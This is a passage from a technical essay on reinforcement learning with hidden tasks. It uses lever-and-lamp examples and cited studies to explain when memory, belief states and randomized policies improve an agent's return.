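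Between a reliable lamp and no lamp at all, there are lamps that are usually right. Suppose the lamp stays on over the same lever for all ten pulls, and that this is the paying lever with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5. The best reactive policy is to follow the lamp, which earns $10q$. An agent with memory can follow the lamp and switch for good if the first pull fails. It earns 10 if the lamp is right and 9 if it is wrong, for an average of

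$$10q + 9(1 - q) = 9 + q$$

No policy can do better, because the first pull succeeds with probability at most $q$ and each of the other nine yields at most 1. The gain from memory is therefore $(9 + q) - 10q = 9(1 - q)$.

| Chance that the lamp is right | Follow the lamp | Follow it, switch after a failure | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 9.75 | 2.25 |
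| 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A task can therefore be more or less visible, and the gain from memory shrinks steadily as the lamp becomes more reliable. The gain also grows with the length of the episode. Over $T$ pulls it is $(T-1)(1-q)$, so for a lamp that is right 99% of the time, the gain is only 0.09 over ten pulls but about 10 over a thousand.

The lamp helps an agent that can learn much less than it helps a reactive agent. The learning agent earns 9.5 without the lamp, so the lamp adds only $q - 0.5$, at most half a payout. For a reactive agent, it adds ten times as much, $10q - 5$. If the payouts are hidden until the end, however, the first observation is enough for every value of $q$, and the most any agent can earn is $10q$.

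In *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) study the general version of this problem, in which the agent receives a hint about the hidden task before the episode and the hint stays fixed throughout. In one of their examples, a dialogue system doesn't fully know its user's preferences. The best policy may use both the hint and the history. They mainly study how many episodes it takes to find a good policy. Without a hint, this number can grow exponentially with the number of possible tasks. They prove that a weak hint removes this exponential growth, as long as different beliefs about the task lead to measurably different distributions of hints. Such a hint can therefore make training much easier even if it adds little to the best policy's return.

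### What breaks sufficiency

A task, as defined here, stays fixed for the whole episode. If it can change without the agent seeing, a stored cue can go out of date. Suppose the lamp is on for the first pull only, and after every pull there is a 10% chance that the paying lever changes. An agent that sticks to the lever it first saw lit averages about 7.2 payouts. An agent that stays after a payout and switches after a failure does better. Each pull shows it which lever was paying at that moment, so its next pull succeeds with probability 0.9, for an expected total of $1 + 9 \times 0.9 = 9.1$. The agent now has to respond to evidence throughout the episode. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes how to fit such cases into the standard theory by treating the task as an unobserved part of the state about which the agent must form beliefs.

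Changes that the agent can see are easier to handle. If the lamp stays on and moves with the lever that gives the reward, a reactive policy is still optimal. If a new cue appears briefly at each change, the agent has to overwrite the old one but doesn't have to infer anything. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a test by joining T-mazes end to end, with a new sign at the start of each corridor. With one, three or ten corridors, each fixed at five steps, their LSTM agent succeeded every time. A memoryless network succeeded in half of the episodes with one corridor, 24% with three and practically none with ten. Several newer memory designs could keep a single cue but became unreliable when they had to replace it repeatedly.

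A cue can also be insufficient because several tasks share it. Suppose there are four levers, and the lamp lights up two of them, only one of which gives a reward. The lamp rules out two tasks, but the agent still has to find out which of the two lit levers gives the reward, just as in the dark room. Real labels are often shared in this way. Two visitors to a website may have the same age, gender and location but want different things, and the site can only distinguish them by their clicks.

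### Storing the cue in the world

An agent without internal memory can still use a cue that has disappeared if its own actions leave a trace that it can observe later. In Repeat First, one of the tasks that Ni and colleagues analyse, the agent earns rewards by repeating the first observation of the episode. The reward may depend on something hundreds of steps back, but the agent only has to remember its previous action and repeat it. This also works for levers when the lamp goes out after the first pull, as long as the agent can observe which lever it is standing beside. It walks to the lit lever, and once the lamp is out, it pulls whichever lever is next to it. This reactive policy earns 10. The same approach fails in Bakker's maze, because every cell of the corridor looks the same and the agent walks east whatever the sign shows.

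In a physical T-maze, a robot can use its position in place of memory. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, explain that if the sign is on the left or right side of the corridor, a purely reactive robot can move towards it and then follow the nearby wall around the correct corner. They evolved simulated robots to solve a harder double T-maze, with two signs, two junctions and four possible destinations. The best reactive robot still reached the right destination in 71.7% of trials. It ended the first corridor in different positions depending on the signs, and its position affected how it turned. The best robots from the two designs with internal memory reached 92.8% and 96.3%, although the three designs didn't differ significantly across all the evolved robots.

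Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize such traces in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier. A folded page, for example, shows a reader that someone had the book open there. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from that history without losing any information about the next observation. In their experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a grid, and a simple agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. This is weak evidence that the path serves as memory, since a ready-made path also shows the agent where to go. Another of their experiments tests this more directly, because the path forms while the agent moves around.

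Trained agents can discover this kind of storage on their own. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave agents a task in which two flashes appear on a screen, separated by 10 to 100 frames. The agent then has to wait the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. No single frame shows how long the interval was. A recurrent agent learned the task almost perfectly, using internal activity that rose between the flashes and fell afterwards. A feedforward agent, which has no internal memory, learned it too. After the first flash it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed. At the second flash it switched to another path, which brought its gaze to the target at about the right time.

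The feedforward agent learned more slowly than the recurrent one and was less accurate, especially on intervals it hadn't trained on. It also did much worse when Deverett and colleagues calculated training updates from 10 steps at a time instead of 100, while the recurrent agent still did well. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) suggests why external memory is harder to learn. Training can adjust an internal memory directly by following gradients back through the network, but it can't follow them through the environment. The post speculates that large feedforward agents might still use the environment as memory to run whole learning algorithms, which would take far more than storing the length of an interval. Deverett and colleagues' result already means that a feedforward agent's success doesn't prove that each observation contains everything the task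 requires.

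## Why does a hidden task require a belief over tasks?

If later evidence can change how likely each task is, storing the first observation is no longer enough. The agent has to combine everything it has seen, and a belief over tasks does this without losing any information the agent needs. The proof replaces the task's identity in the state with this belief, then applies the result for visible tasks.

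### Putting the belief into the state

The environment's state is still $(s,c)$ and $c$ still never changes, but now the agent observes only $s$. That makes the problem a POMDP whose unseen part is a constant. Write $P_c(s', r \mid s,a)$ for the probability, in task $c$, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(c) = \frac{b_t(c)\, P_c(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{c'} b_t(c')\, P_{c'}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

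The agent multiplies the old probability of each task by the probability that this task would have produced the latest outcome, then rescales so the results add up to 1. It starts from $p(c)$, adjusted for the starting state if some tasks start there more often than others.

The agent's policy doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels out, as Humplik and colleagues prove. The agent picks its actions without seeing $c$, so its choices are no evidence about $c$. Two agents with the same history should therefore hold the same belief, even if their policies differ.

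The probability of the next outcome is an average over the tasks that are still possible:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s',\, r_t = r \mid h_t, a) = \sum_c b_t(c)\, P_c(s', r \mid s_t, a)$$

On the right, the history matters only through $s_t$ and $b_t$. Bayes' rule then computes the next belief from the same two things, the action and the outcome. So the pair $(s,b)$ has the Markov property, and it has a Bellman equation of its own:

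$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \sum_c b(c) \Big[ r_c(s,a) + \sum_{s',r} P_c(s',r \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s',b') \Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the outcome $(s',r)$. With finitely many tasks, states, actions, rewards and steps, only finitely many beliefs can ever occur, so the earlier proof by backward induction applies unchanged. Some policy that uses only the state, the belief and the time step does as well as any policy at all. It is a Markov policy again, one level up. The difference is that $c$ was fixed for the whole episode whereas $b$ moves with the evidence, so a policy that depends on $b$ generally depends on the history.

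This larger MDP is called the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and it is a special case of an older construction that replaces the hidden state of any POMDP with a probability distribution over that state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers readers to Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) for the Bayes-adaptive MDP. For the fact that the distribution is sufficient, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), while Humplik and colleagues cite the 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues.

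In the dark room the state never changes, so all the evidence about the task is in the payouts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a Bellman equation that takes the rewards as known and updates the belief only from changes of state. Under that equation, the belief would stay at one half for all ten pulls. Humplik and colleagues call conditioning on past rewards a "subtle, yet important" extension of the usual POMDP.

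### What the belief is worth with levers

In the dark room, let $b$ be the probability that left pays, with $n$ pulls remaining. If the agent pulls left, it earns $n$ if left pays and $n-1$ if it doesn't, because one pull settles the matter. That averages to $n-1+b$. Pulling right first averages $n-b$, so

$$V(b) = n - 1 + \max(b,\, 1-b)$$

With ten pulls and even odds, this again gives 9.5. A reactive agent can pull left with any probability $p_t$ on pull $t$. That pull earns $p_t$ on average if left pays and $1-p_t$ if right pays. These two values average one half for any $p_t$, so every reactive policy earns 5 on average over the ten pulls.

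The value plotted against $b$ is a V shape with its lowest point at even odds. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves that, for every POMDP with a finite number of steps left, the optimal value is likewise a convex function of the belief, made of flat pieces. A complete plan lists what to do after every possible history. Its expected return is the average of its returns in the separate tasks, weighted by the belief, so it is a straight line in $b$. The optimal value is the highest of these lines at each point, which makes it convex. The possible beliefs after an observation average out to the current belief, so by convexity the value after the observation is on average at least as high. Evidence therefore never lowers the best expected return if getting it sacrifices no reward. In the dark room, the first pull moves the belief from one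 half to 0 or 1, which raises the value of the other nine pulls from 8.5 to 9.

Even so, acting on a belief can't beat knowing the task. *Better Optimism By Bayes* notes that the Bayes-adaptive policy's expected performance is at most that of the optimal policy for the known model. In the dark room, an agent that doesn't know the task loses only half a payout on average, because there are just two levers.

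With ten levers, only one of which pays, the price is much higher. An agent that knows the task still earns 10 from ten pulls. An agent with memory tries the levers one by one until it finds the right one, which is equally likely to happen on any pull from the first to the tenth. If it happens on pull $k$, the agent earns $11-k$, so it averages

$$\frac{10 + 9 + \dots + 1}{10} = 5.5$$

The agent with memory can't do better, because before the first payout it learns only which levers have failed, and repeating one wastes a pull. A reactive agent hits the paying lever one time in ten and earns 1. Memory therefore adds 4.5, just as with two levers, but this time the agent loses another 4.5 because it doesn't know at the start which lever pays.

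So far, a single payout has been enough to identify the task. Suppose instead that there are two levers, and that the better one pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A payout from the left lever is four times as likely if left is better, so it multiplies the odds that left is better by 4. A miss on the left lever divides those odds by 4. Results from the right lever have the opposite effect. Let $k$ be the number of results that favoured left minus the number that favoured right. If the odds started even, they are now $4^k$ to 1 that left is better. The agent can therefore store its whole belief as a running count, $k$, without remembering the order of the results or doing any multiplication.

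With three pulls, an agent that knows the task earns $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ on average, and a reactive agent earns 1.5. The agent that keeps count has to guess on the first pull, which earns 0.5 on average. After that pull, one lever has probability 0.8 of being the better one, and pulling it pays with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If it pays, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the third pull is worth about 0.76. If it doesn't, the odds are even again and the third pull is worth 0.5. The third pull therefore also averages 0.68, and the total is 1.86.

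Both levers give equally good evidence here, so the agent can always pull the one that looks better and never has to give up a payout to learn. In general, an agent may have to give up some payout to learn.

### An action that is wrong in every task

The room with ten levers could also have a switch. Pressing it uses up one pull and lights the lamp over the paying lever, but only for the next pull. An agent with memory should press the switch first and then pull the right lever nine times, for a return of 9. On average, trying one lever before pressing would earn $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, and trial and error alone would earn 5.5.

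But if the agent knew which of the ten tasks it faced, pressing the switch would always be a mistake, because it would lose one payout and learn nothing new. The best action for an agent that doesn't know the task is therefore one that no informed agent would take. Pressing the switch beats trial and error only when there are enough levers. With three levers the two strategies tie at 9, and with two levers pressing the switch is worse.

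| Room | Task visible | Task hidden, with memory | Task hidden, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers, ten pulls | 10 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Ten levers, ten pulls | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Ten levers and a switch, ten pulls | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Two noisy levers, three pulls | 2.4 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

(The reactive agent earns 5 with the switch by pressing it whenever the room is dark and pulling the lit lever whenever it isn't.)

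So you can't, in general, build the best policy for a hidden task out of the best policies for the known tasks. Thompson sampling, a popular rule of thumb, takes this approach by drawing one task at random from the current belief and acting as if it were the real one. In the room with the switch, an agent that redraws before every pull would work through the levers and earn 5.5. It would never press the switch, however many levers there were.

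Ghosh and colleagues make a related point in their Proposition B.2, using two equally likely tasks and three actions. One action always gives a reward of 0. Another gives 1 in the first task and −2 in the second, and the last does the reverse. Without memory, either risky action loses half a point per step on average, so the best policy is to always take the safe action, although it isn't optimal in either task.

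They state the proposition for the best *memoryless* policy but drop that word in the main text, and their example doesn't support the broader version unless the discount factor $\gamma$ is small. An agent with memory can take a risky action once, see which task it is in, and collect 1 on every later step. This earns $-\tfrac12 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above one third. So for most discount factors, the best policy with memory starts with an action that is optimal in one of the tasks. The broader claim is still true, and the switch is an example of it.

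### When does the agent need the history?

The earlier formula for what inferior actions cost holds for the new MDP too, with the belief in place of the task:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V_t(s_t,b_t) - Q_t(s_t,b_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief that the history justifies, whether or not the agent keeps track of it. A reactive policy loses nothing only if each action it takes is optimal for every belief that could accompany its current observation. The gain from memory is zero if some reactive policy meets this condition and positive otherwise. In the dark room, the agent's history before its second pull may justify certainty in left or certainty in right, and no single action is optimal for both.

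The gain is zero if a single policy is optimal in every possible task. A natural test is to look for what Benjamins and colleagues call a "conflict state", where two tasks have different optimal actions. But their proposition covers only two tasks, and checking a larger family pair by pair can wrongly suggest that one policy is optimal in all of them. Suppose a dark room has three levers, one of them broken, and the other two always pay 1. Any two of the three possible tasks share a lever that pays in both, so no pair is in conflict, but no lever pays in all three. A reactive agent earns about 6.7 on average from ten pulls, while one that switches levers after a miss earns about 9.7.

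Benjamins and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can see the context. They call a policy optimal only if it is best in each context, not just on average. Even the best policy in the dark room doesn't meet this standard, because an agent that tries left first gets 9 instead of 10 when the reward is on the right. The theorem therefore concerns the value of seeing the task and leaves open whether the history could make up for not seeing it.

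In the three-state example, the same action earns 10 in one context and 1 in the other two. If the agent chooses only once, the evidence arrives too late to use, as in a dark room with a single pull. If it returns to the start and chooses again, it has already learned everything from the first attempt, having seen both where the action leads and what it earns there.

For memory to help, the tasks must conflict, and the agent must get evidence about which task it faces early enough to act on it. Getting that evidence must also be worthwhile. In the example with two risky actions, the tasks conflict and trying a risky action once reveals the task, but with a discount factor below one third, the expected loss from the try exceeds the expected later gain. The best policy is therefore to take the safe action forever, so the belief never changes and the gain from memory is zero.

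A conflict can matter even if it is very unlikely to arise. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case where one policy is optimal with probability as close to 1 as you like, yet does worse than acting at random. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of episodes and loses 200 per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of episodes, but it loses 1.01 per step on average. Choosing between the two by coin toss at each step loses half as much. An agent with memory can try the action once and stop if it turns out badly. The first try loses 1.01 on average and each later step earns 0.99 on average, so the average total is positive if episodes last three steps or more.

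Finally, the evidence may stay visible, like the cues that agents store in the world. If the switch leaves the lamp on for the rest of the episode, the reactive rule "press if the room is dark, otherwise pull the lit lever" earns 9, the most any policy can earn.

### How much of the belief does it need?

The proof shows that the belief is sufficient, but not that the agent needs it. Humplik and colleagues remark in passing that many tasks don't require the full belief, and *ContraBAR* (2023) describes the belief as one popular sufficient statistic. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* defines a sufficient summary as one that gives the same probabilities for the hidden state as the whole history does, and that the agent can update from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. The running count for the noisy levers has both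 properties, even though it is a whole number and not a probability.

An agent can often act optimally without tracking its full belief. In the room with ten levers, the belief depends on which levers the agent has ruled out, which gives 1,023 possible beliefs. But an agent that tries the levers from left to right only needs to remember the number of the lever to pull next. It keeps the same number after a payout and adds 1 after a miss. Ten values are enough because the agent never reaches most of the possible beliefs.

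The three noisy pulls are a starker case. After a payout and a miss on the same lever, the odds are even, so going on with that lever is as good as changing. The second result therefore never makes it necessary to change levers, and an agent that remembers only the first result also earns 1.86. It would be wrong about the odds after the second pull, but that wouldn't cost it anything. With four pulls, the running count begins to pay, and earns 2.60 against 2.54. Over a hundred pulls, the difference is large:

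| Rule for the noisy levers, 100 pulls | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Reactive | 50 |
| Stay after a payout, switch after a miss | 67.8 |
| Keep the running count | 79.2 |
| Task known | 80 |

The agent must treat two histories differently when no single action is best after both. A hidden task requires a belief in this sense, but the proof does not require the agent to represent probabilities explicitly. Whether trained networks do so anyway is an empirical question.

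An agent that can see neither the task nor the state, for instance because its sensors are noisy, needs a joint belief over both. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021) study this case in *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent in the dark room can pull the lever in front of it or walk to the other one, but doesn't know which lever it is standing at. A payout shows that this lever pays, but not whether the agent is on the left or the right, or which side pays. Separate beliefs about the agent's position and the paying side would both still be at even odds, giving it no reason to stay. Only a joint belief includes the fact that the agent is on the side that pays. Akuzawa and colleagues approximate the joint belief with two separate ones, which would lose this fact unless the network's learned version of the "state" happened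 to include it.

Computing the best policy is harder than storing the belief it needs. One of Humplik and colleagues' test problems has 20 levers and 100 pulls, with each lever's chance of paying out drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The belief depends only on how many times each lever has paid out and how many times it has missed, so 40 counts are enough to store it. But those counts can take more than $10^{35}$ combinations over an episode, and the Bellman equation covers all of them. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the equation computationally intractable, and practical methods approximate it.

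### Acting at random instead of remembering

In an ordinary MDP, a reactive agent never needs to randomize. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that it may need to when it can't see the state. The paper's example has two hidden states that look the same and two actions. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns $R$ is different in each state. An agent that always takes the same action therefore earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ on every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages 0 per step. If the discount factor is above one half, the coin toss does better than always taking the same action, by a margin that grows without limit as $R$ grows. It also does worse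 than an agent that sees the state, which can earn $R$ on every step, and that margin grows without limit too.

The hidden state in that example keeps changing, whereas a task stays fixed. With a fixed task, randomizing does nothing for the agent in the dark room, who earns 5 regardless. It does help in a search that continues until the agent succeeds, because an agent that always looks in the same wrong place never finishes. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, work out the best way to search without memory. If the target is in place $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the agent looks there with probability $\pi_i$ each time, the expected number of attempts is $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$. Minimizing this, with the $\pi_i$ adding up to 1, gives

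$$\pi_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}$$

Suppose a key is in the top drawer with probability 0.9 and in the bottom drawer with probability 0.1. An agent without memory does best by opening the top drawer with probability 0.75 on each attempt, and finds the key in 1.6 attempts on average. Opening each drawer in proportion to its probability would take 2 attempts, the same as tossing a coin. An agent with memory can open the top drawer and then, if the key isn't there, the bottom one, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

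All this assumes that the agent can't see the time step. If it can, a fixed schedule of "top drawer first, bottom drawer second" is reactive and also needs only 1.1 attempts. Singh and colleagues note that alternating between their two actions would do far better than tossing a coin, but they rule it out because it requires remembering how much time has elapsed. In an episode of fixed length with a visible clock, randomizing never helps a reactive agent. Each combination of state and time comes up at most once per episode, so the expected return is linear in the action probabilities for that combination, and the agent can move all the probability onto one action without lowering the return. But a clock can't replace memory of results. The reactive agent in the dark room earns 5 with or without a clock.

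When randomizing helps, the agent has to do it in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with a goal at either the far left or the far right end, each equally likely. Any other end sends the agent back to the top. With ten turns, an agent that tosses a coin at every turn needs 1,024 passes through the tree on average. An agent that tosses a coin only at the top, then keeps turning the same way, needs 2. It has no memory, but its position in the tree shows which way it first turned. An agent with memory needs 1.5, because it never tries the same end twice.

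This is a problem for training methods that encourage randomness everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for unpredictable actions, can produce the square-root rule if the designer picks a suitable reward, but they don't give a general way to find that reward. Ghosh and colleagues use the tree to prove that policies with a fixed minimum amount of randomness in every state can do almost as badly as pure chance. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports a proof by Littman that computing the best memoryless policy directly is also difficult. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

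## Do trained agents behave as the argument predicts?

The proofs describe the best possible policies, which training may not find. Showing an agent its task or giving it a memory therefore helps only if the agent learns to use that information or memory. The most direct test keeps the environment fixed and changes only whether the agent can see the task.

### Hiding and showing the task

Benjamins and colleagues compared a generalist agent with specialists in CARL, their library of standard environments with adjustable physical properties such as gravity and friction. In one environment, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They trained one generalist on 64 randomly chosen pole lengths without telling it the length, and trained a separate specialist for each length. The generalist's mean and median scores were at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and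 it finished about 40% fewer episodes. The gap was smaller in a similar test with a pendulum.

However, each specialist not only faces a known length but also has its entire network and training run devoted to that length. A generalist that could see the pole's length might also have trailed the specialists, so the hidden length may account for only part of the 30-point gap.

A cleaner comparison trains the same generalist with and without the task in its observation. Benjamins and colleagues tried this with a simulated walker, varying the viscosity of its surroundings between 1 and 2.5 times the normal value. Agents that received the viscosity as an input learned faster and more steadily, and ended with better scores. But when the length of the pendulum varied, agents that received the length did no better on average than agents that didn't. (Some of the 20 training runs never learned anything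 useful, so the averages are uncertain and could conceal a modest effect.)

Both results are consistent with the argument. Seeing the task raises the best return a reactive agent can achieve only if different tasks require different actions in the same state. The walker may need a different gait in a thicker medium. The pendulum agent sees the angle and speed at every step, so it can correct a push that was too weak or too strong. A single rule may therefore work nearly as well for every length.

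The argument implies that seeing the task can't lower the best achievable return, because an agent can always ignore an extra input. Yet the agents that couldn't see the task sometimes did better. They were far ahead on some pendulum lengths and in an experiment that varied pole length and gravity together. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out, so the agent doesn't need to know either. That would explain why both kinds of agent might do equally well, but not why the agents that could see the task did worse, so that difference must come from training.

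Two of their other findings point the same way. When they gave the pendulum agent every physical property as an input, including those that never varied, often some of the runs failed to learn a meaningful policy. When they tuned their training algorithms, they found good settings more often and more reliably for agents that couldn't see the task.

An experiment with Super Mario levels shows how a task can be visible without a label. Two versions of an agent saw pictures of the game, and one also received the random noise from which a program had generated the level. They did almost equally well on the 16 training levels, presumably because the pictures already showed the obstacles ahead. On 16 new levels, the version with the noise got further. The proofs don't cover this kind of generalization because they assume that the agent already has the best policy for a known distribution of tasks.

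The agents on CartPole, the pendulum and the walker were standard designs that act only on the current observation. The experiments therefore measure how much a reactive agent gains from seeing its task. In the two-lever task, that gain is the difference between 5 and 10. The experiments don't measure how much of the gain an agent with memory could have achieved without seeing the task.

### An odour that may mean nothing

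*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with memory on two versions of a task from research on mice. An odour appears, and a reward follows 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in the first version but is omitted in 10% of trials in the second. The networks took no actions and were trained only to predict future reward, not to represent beliefs.

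The first version looks like the lit room, because the odour settles whether a reward is coming. But the network observes nothing at all for most of the trial, so it has to remember that there was an odour and how long ago. That makes it more like the lamp that flashes once. The second version also requires the network to treat silence as evidence. Just after the odour, the probability that a reward is on its way is 0.9. If half of the rewards that come would have come by now, and this one hasn't, the probability is

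$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

and after 2.8 seconds it is zero.

The trained networks reflected this difference. In the first version, a late reward produced a smaller prediction error than an early one, because a reward that is certain to come becomes more likely at each moment as time runs out. In the second, a late reward produced a larger error, because the longer the wait, the more likely it was that no reward would come. Dopamine activity in the mice had shown the same reversal. Hennig and colleagues also gave each network an odour with no reward and measured how long its activity took to settle. Networks trained on the second version mostly settled soon after the last possible reward time. Every network trained on the first version took longer than every network trained on the second. The first version had never omitted a reward, so it had not trained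 the networks to settle when none came.

Hennig and colleagues looked for beliefs directly by trying to reconstruct the exact probabilities from each network's activity with a linear formula. This explained 61% of the variance in the first version and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before training. But being able to reconstruct a belief is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Networks with only two units predicted reward just as well, although their activity contained much less of the belief. Even a random recurrent network could work nearly as well if training adjusted only its output layer, and the belief could be reconstructed from its activity too. Its activity differed from that of the trained networks in timing, taking about 200 steps to settle after an odour, compared with 15 for the belief.

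A third experiment comes closest to a hidden task as defined here. Trials came in blocks of five, with rewards either small or ten times larger throughout a block, and only the rewards showed which kind of block it was. As in the dark room, a single reward is enough to identify the task. After training, the networks' activity followed two paths, one for each kind of block, which stayed separate during the pauses between trials.

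### Agents that find out which task they have

Getting rewards is harder than predicting them, because an agent's actions also determine what evidence it receives. The first well-known demonstrations with acting agents were the recurrent networks of 2016, including RL², which were trained on reward alone, with no bonus for exploring. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained such a network on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward changed from episode to episode, then froze its weights. The network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one. It took longer when the chances were 0.4 and 0.6 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75, and it collected about as much reward as standard algorithms designed for this problem.

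They also trained a network on levers whose chances always added up to 1, and it found the better lever faster on the same test problem. The belief equations predict this, because when the chances add up to 1, a miss on the left lever is also evidence for the right one, which isn't true of independent levers. The best policy for a hidden task therefore depends on the distribution of tasks, even when the task itself is the same.

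In another of their experiments, the levers' chances of reward alternated between stable and shifting periods. The network gave more weight to recent results when the chances were shifting, as people do and as a Bayesian model does. Its rate of adjustment was thousands of times larger than the rate at which training had changed its weights. The weights were frozen during the experiment, so the training algorithm can't have produced this adjustment, but researchers dispute what else the result proves.

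Matching standard algorithms is not the same as matching the best possible policy. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, chose 14 small problems for which they could calculate a Bayesian solution. In ten of them the network predicted random outcomes such as the tosses of a biased coin, and in the other four it chose between two levers. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian solution. This held across ten training runs per problem, and networks trained on episodes of 20 steps also did well when the episodes lasted 30. (For the levers, the comparison used the Gittins index, a rule for choosing levers that is exactly optimal only if the discounted pulls go on forever, so over 20 pulls it is strictly an approximation.)

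Mikulik and colleagues also limited the agent's memory by replacing the recurrent network with a feedforward one that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows "dramatically impaired performance". This is the clearest support here for the second half of the argument, since the tasks were hidden in the same way throughout and only the memory changed. On some problems, a window as long as the whole episode brought performance almost back to the recurrent network's level, but on others performance levelled off lower. An agent that sees the whole episode has all the evidence the recurrent network had, so the remaining shortfall presumably comes from how well the feedforward network could learn to use it.

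### Where is the belief?

A trained network can behave like a Bayesian agent without storing exactly what that agent stores. Mikulik and colleagues tested this by training a second network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other. When they translated a trained network's state into a belief and let the Bayesian agent act on it, the Bayesian agent's output nearly matched the network's. The network's state therefore contained the belief, to a good approximation. Translating in the other direction worked less well. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same belief about a coin, but a network may be in a different state after each, and the belief alone doesn't determine which.

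This fits the earlier result that storing extra information doesn't reduce reward. Mikulik and colleagues note that training doesn't push a network to discard details it doesn't need. The results from untrained networks call for caution, much like those from Hennig and colleagues' random networks. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a sufficiently flexible translator can recover the belief even though the network has learned nothing.

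In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make the network store the belief and little else. They compared two designs with the same layers, in which a recurrent layer feeds into a narrow layer that determines the action. In the first, RL², reward alone trains the whole network. In the second, the recurrent and narrow layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions.

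On the ordinary two-lever problem, both designs earned close to the optimal return. In both, the recurrent layer still held much more information than the belief. The narrow layer came closest to the exact belief in the design that learned to predict. It was further off in the RL² design, so making a layer narrow isn't enough to make it hold a belief. The same pattern appeared in most of the other problems tested.

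RL² also earned less reward in two other problems. One was a hard version of the Tiger problem, in which an agent chooses between two doors. One door hides a treasure and the other a tiger. The agent can give up a little reward to listen for the tiger first, but in this version the sound is unreliable and the tiger moves. (A hidden task as defined here stays the same for the whole episode, so a moving tiger goes slightly beyond that definition.) The other problem had eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but its reward encodes the best lever, so 0.3 means lever 3. An agent that knew the best lever would never pull the eleventh, just as an informed agent would never press the switch in the room with ten levers.

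RL² learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but then failed to use the answer consistently. It had therefore learned to seek evidence, and its difficulty was in turning that evidence into the right action. Learning to predict also helped when conditions changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both designs on a moving tiger that the agent heard correctly 70% of the time, then tested them at 80%. The predictive design averaged a return of about −16, compared with about −26 for RL².

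### A game that memory didn't solve

These problems are small enough for researchers to calculate the best policy, which may also make them easy to learn. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a much richer problem. The agent dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable, and each episode has its own "chemistry", which determines what the potions do and what each kind of stone is worth. There are 167,424 possible chemistries. An episode consists of ten trials with the same chemistry, so what the agent finds out in the first trial remains useful in the other nine.

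| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Keeps an exact belief about the chemistry | 284.4 |
| Trained agent with a transformer memory | 156.2 |
| Uses potions at random until a stone reaches its top value | 145.7 |

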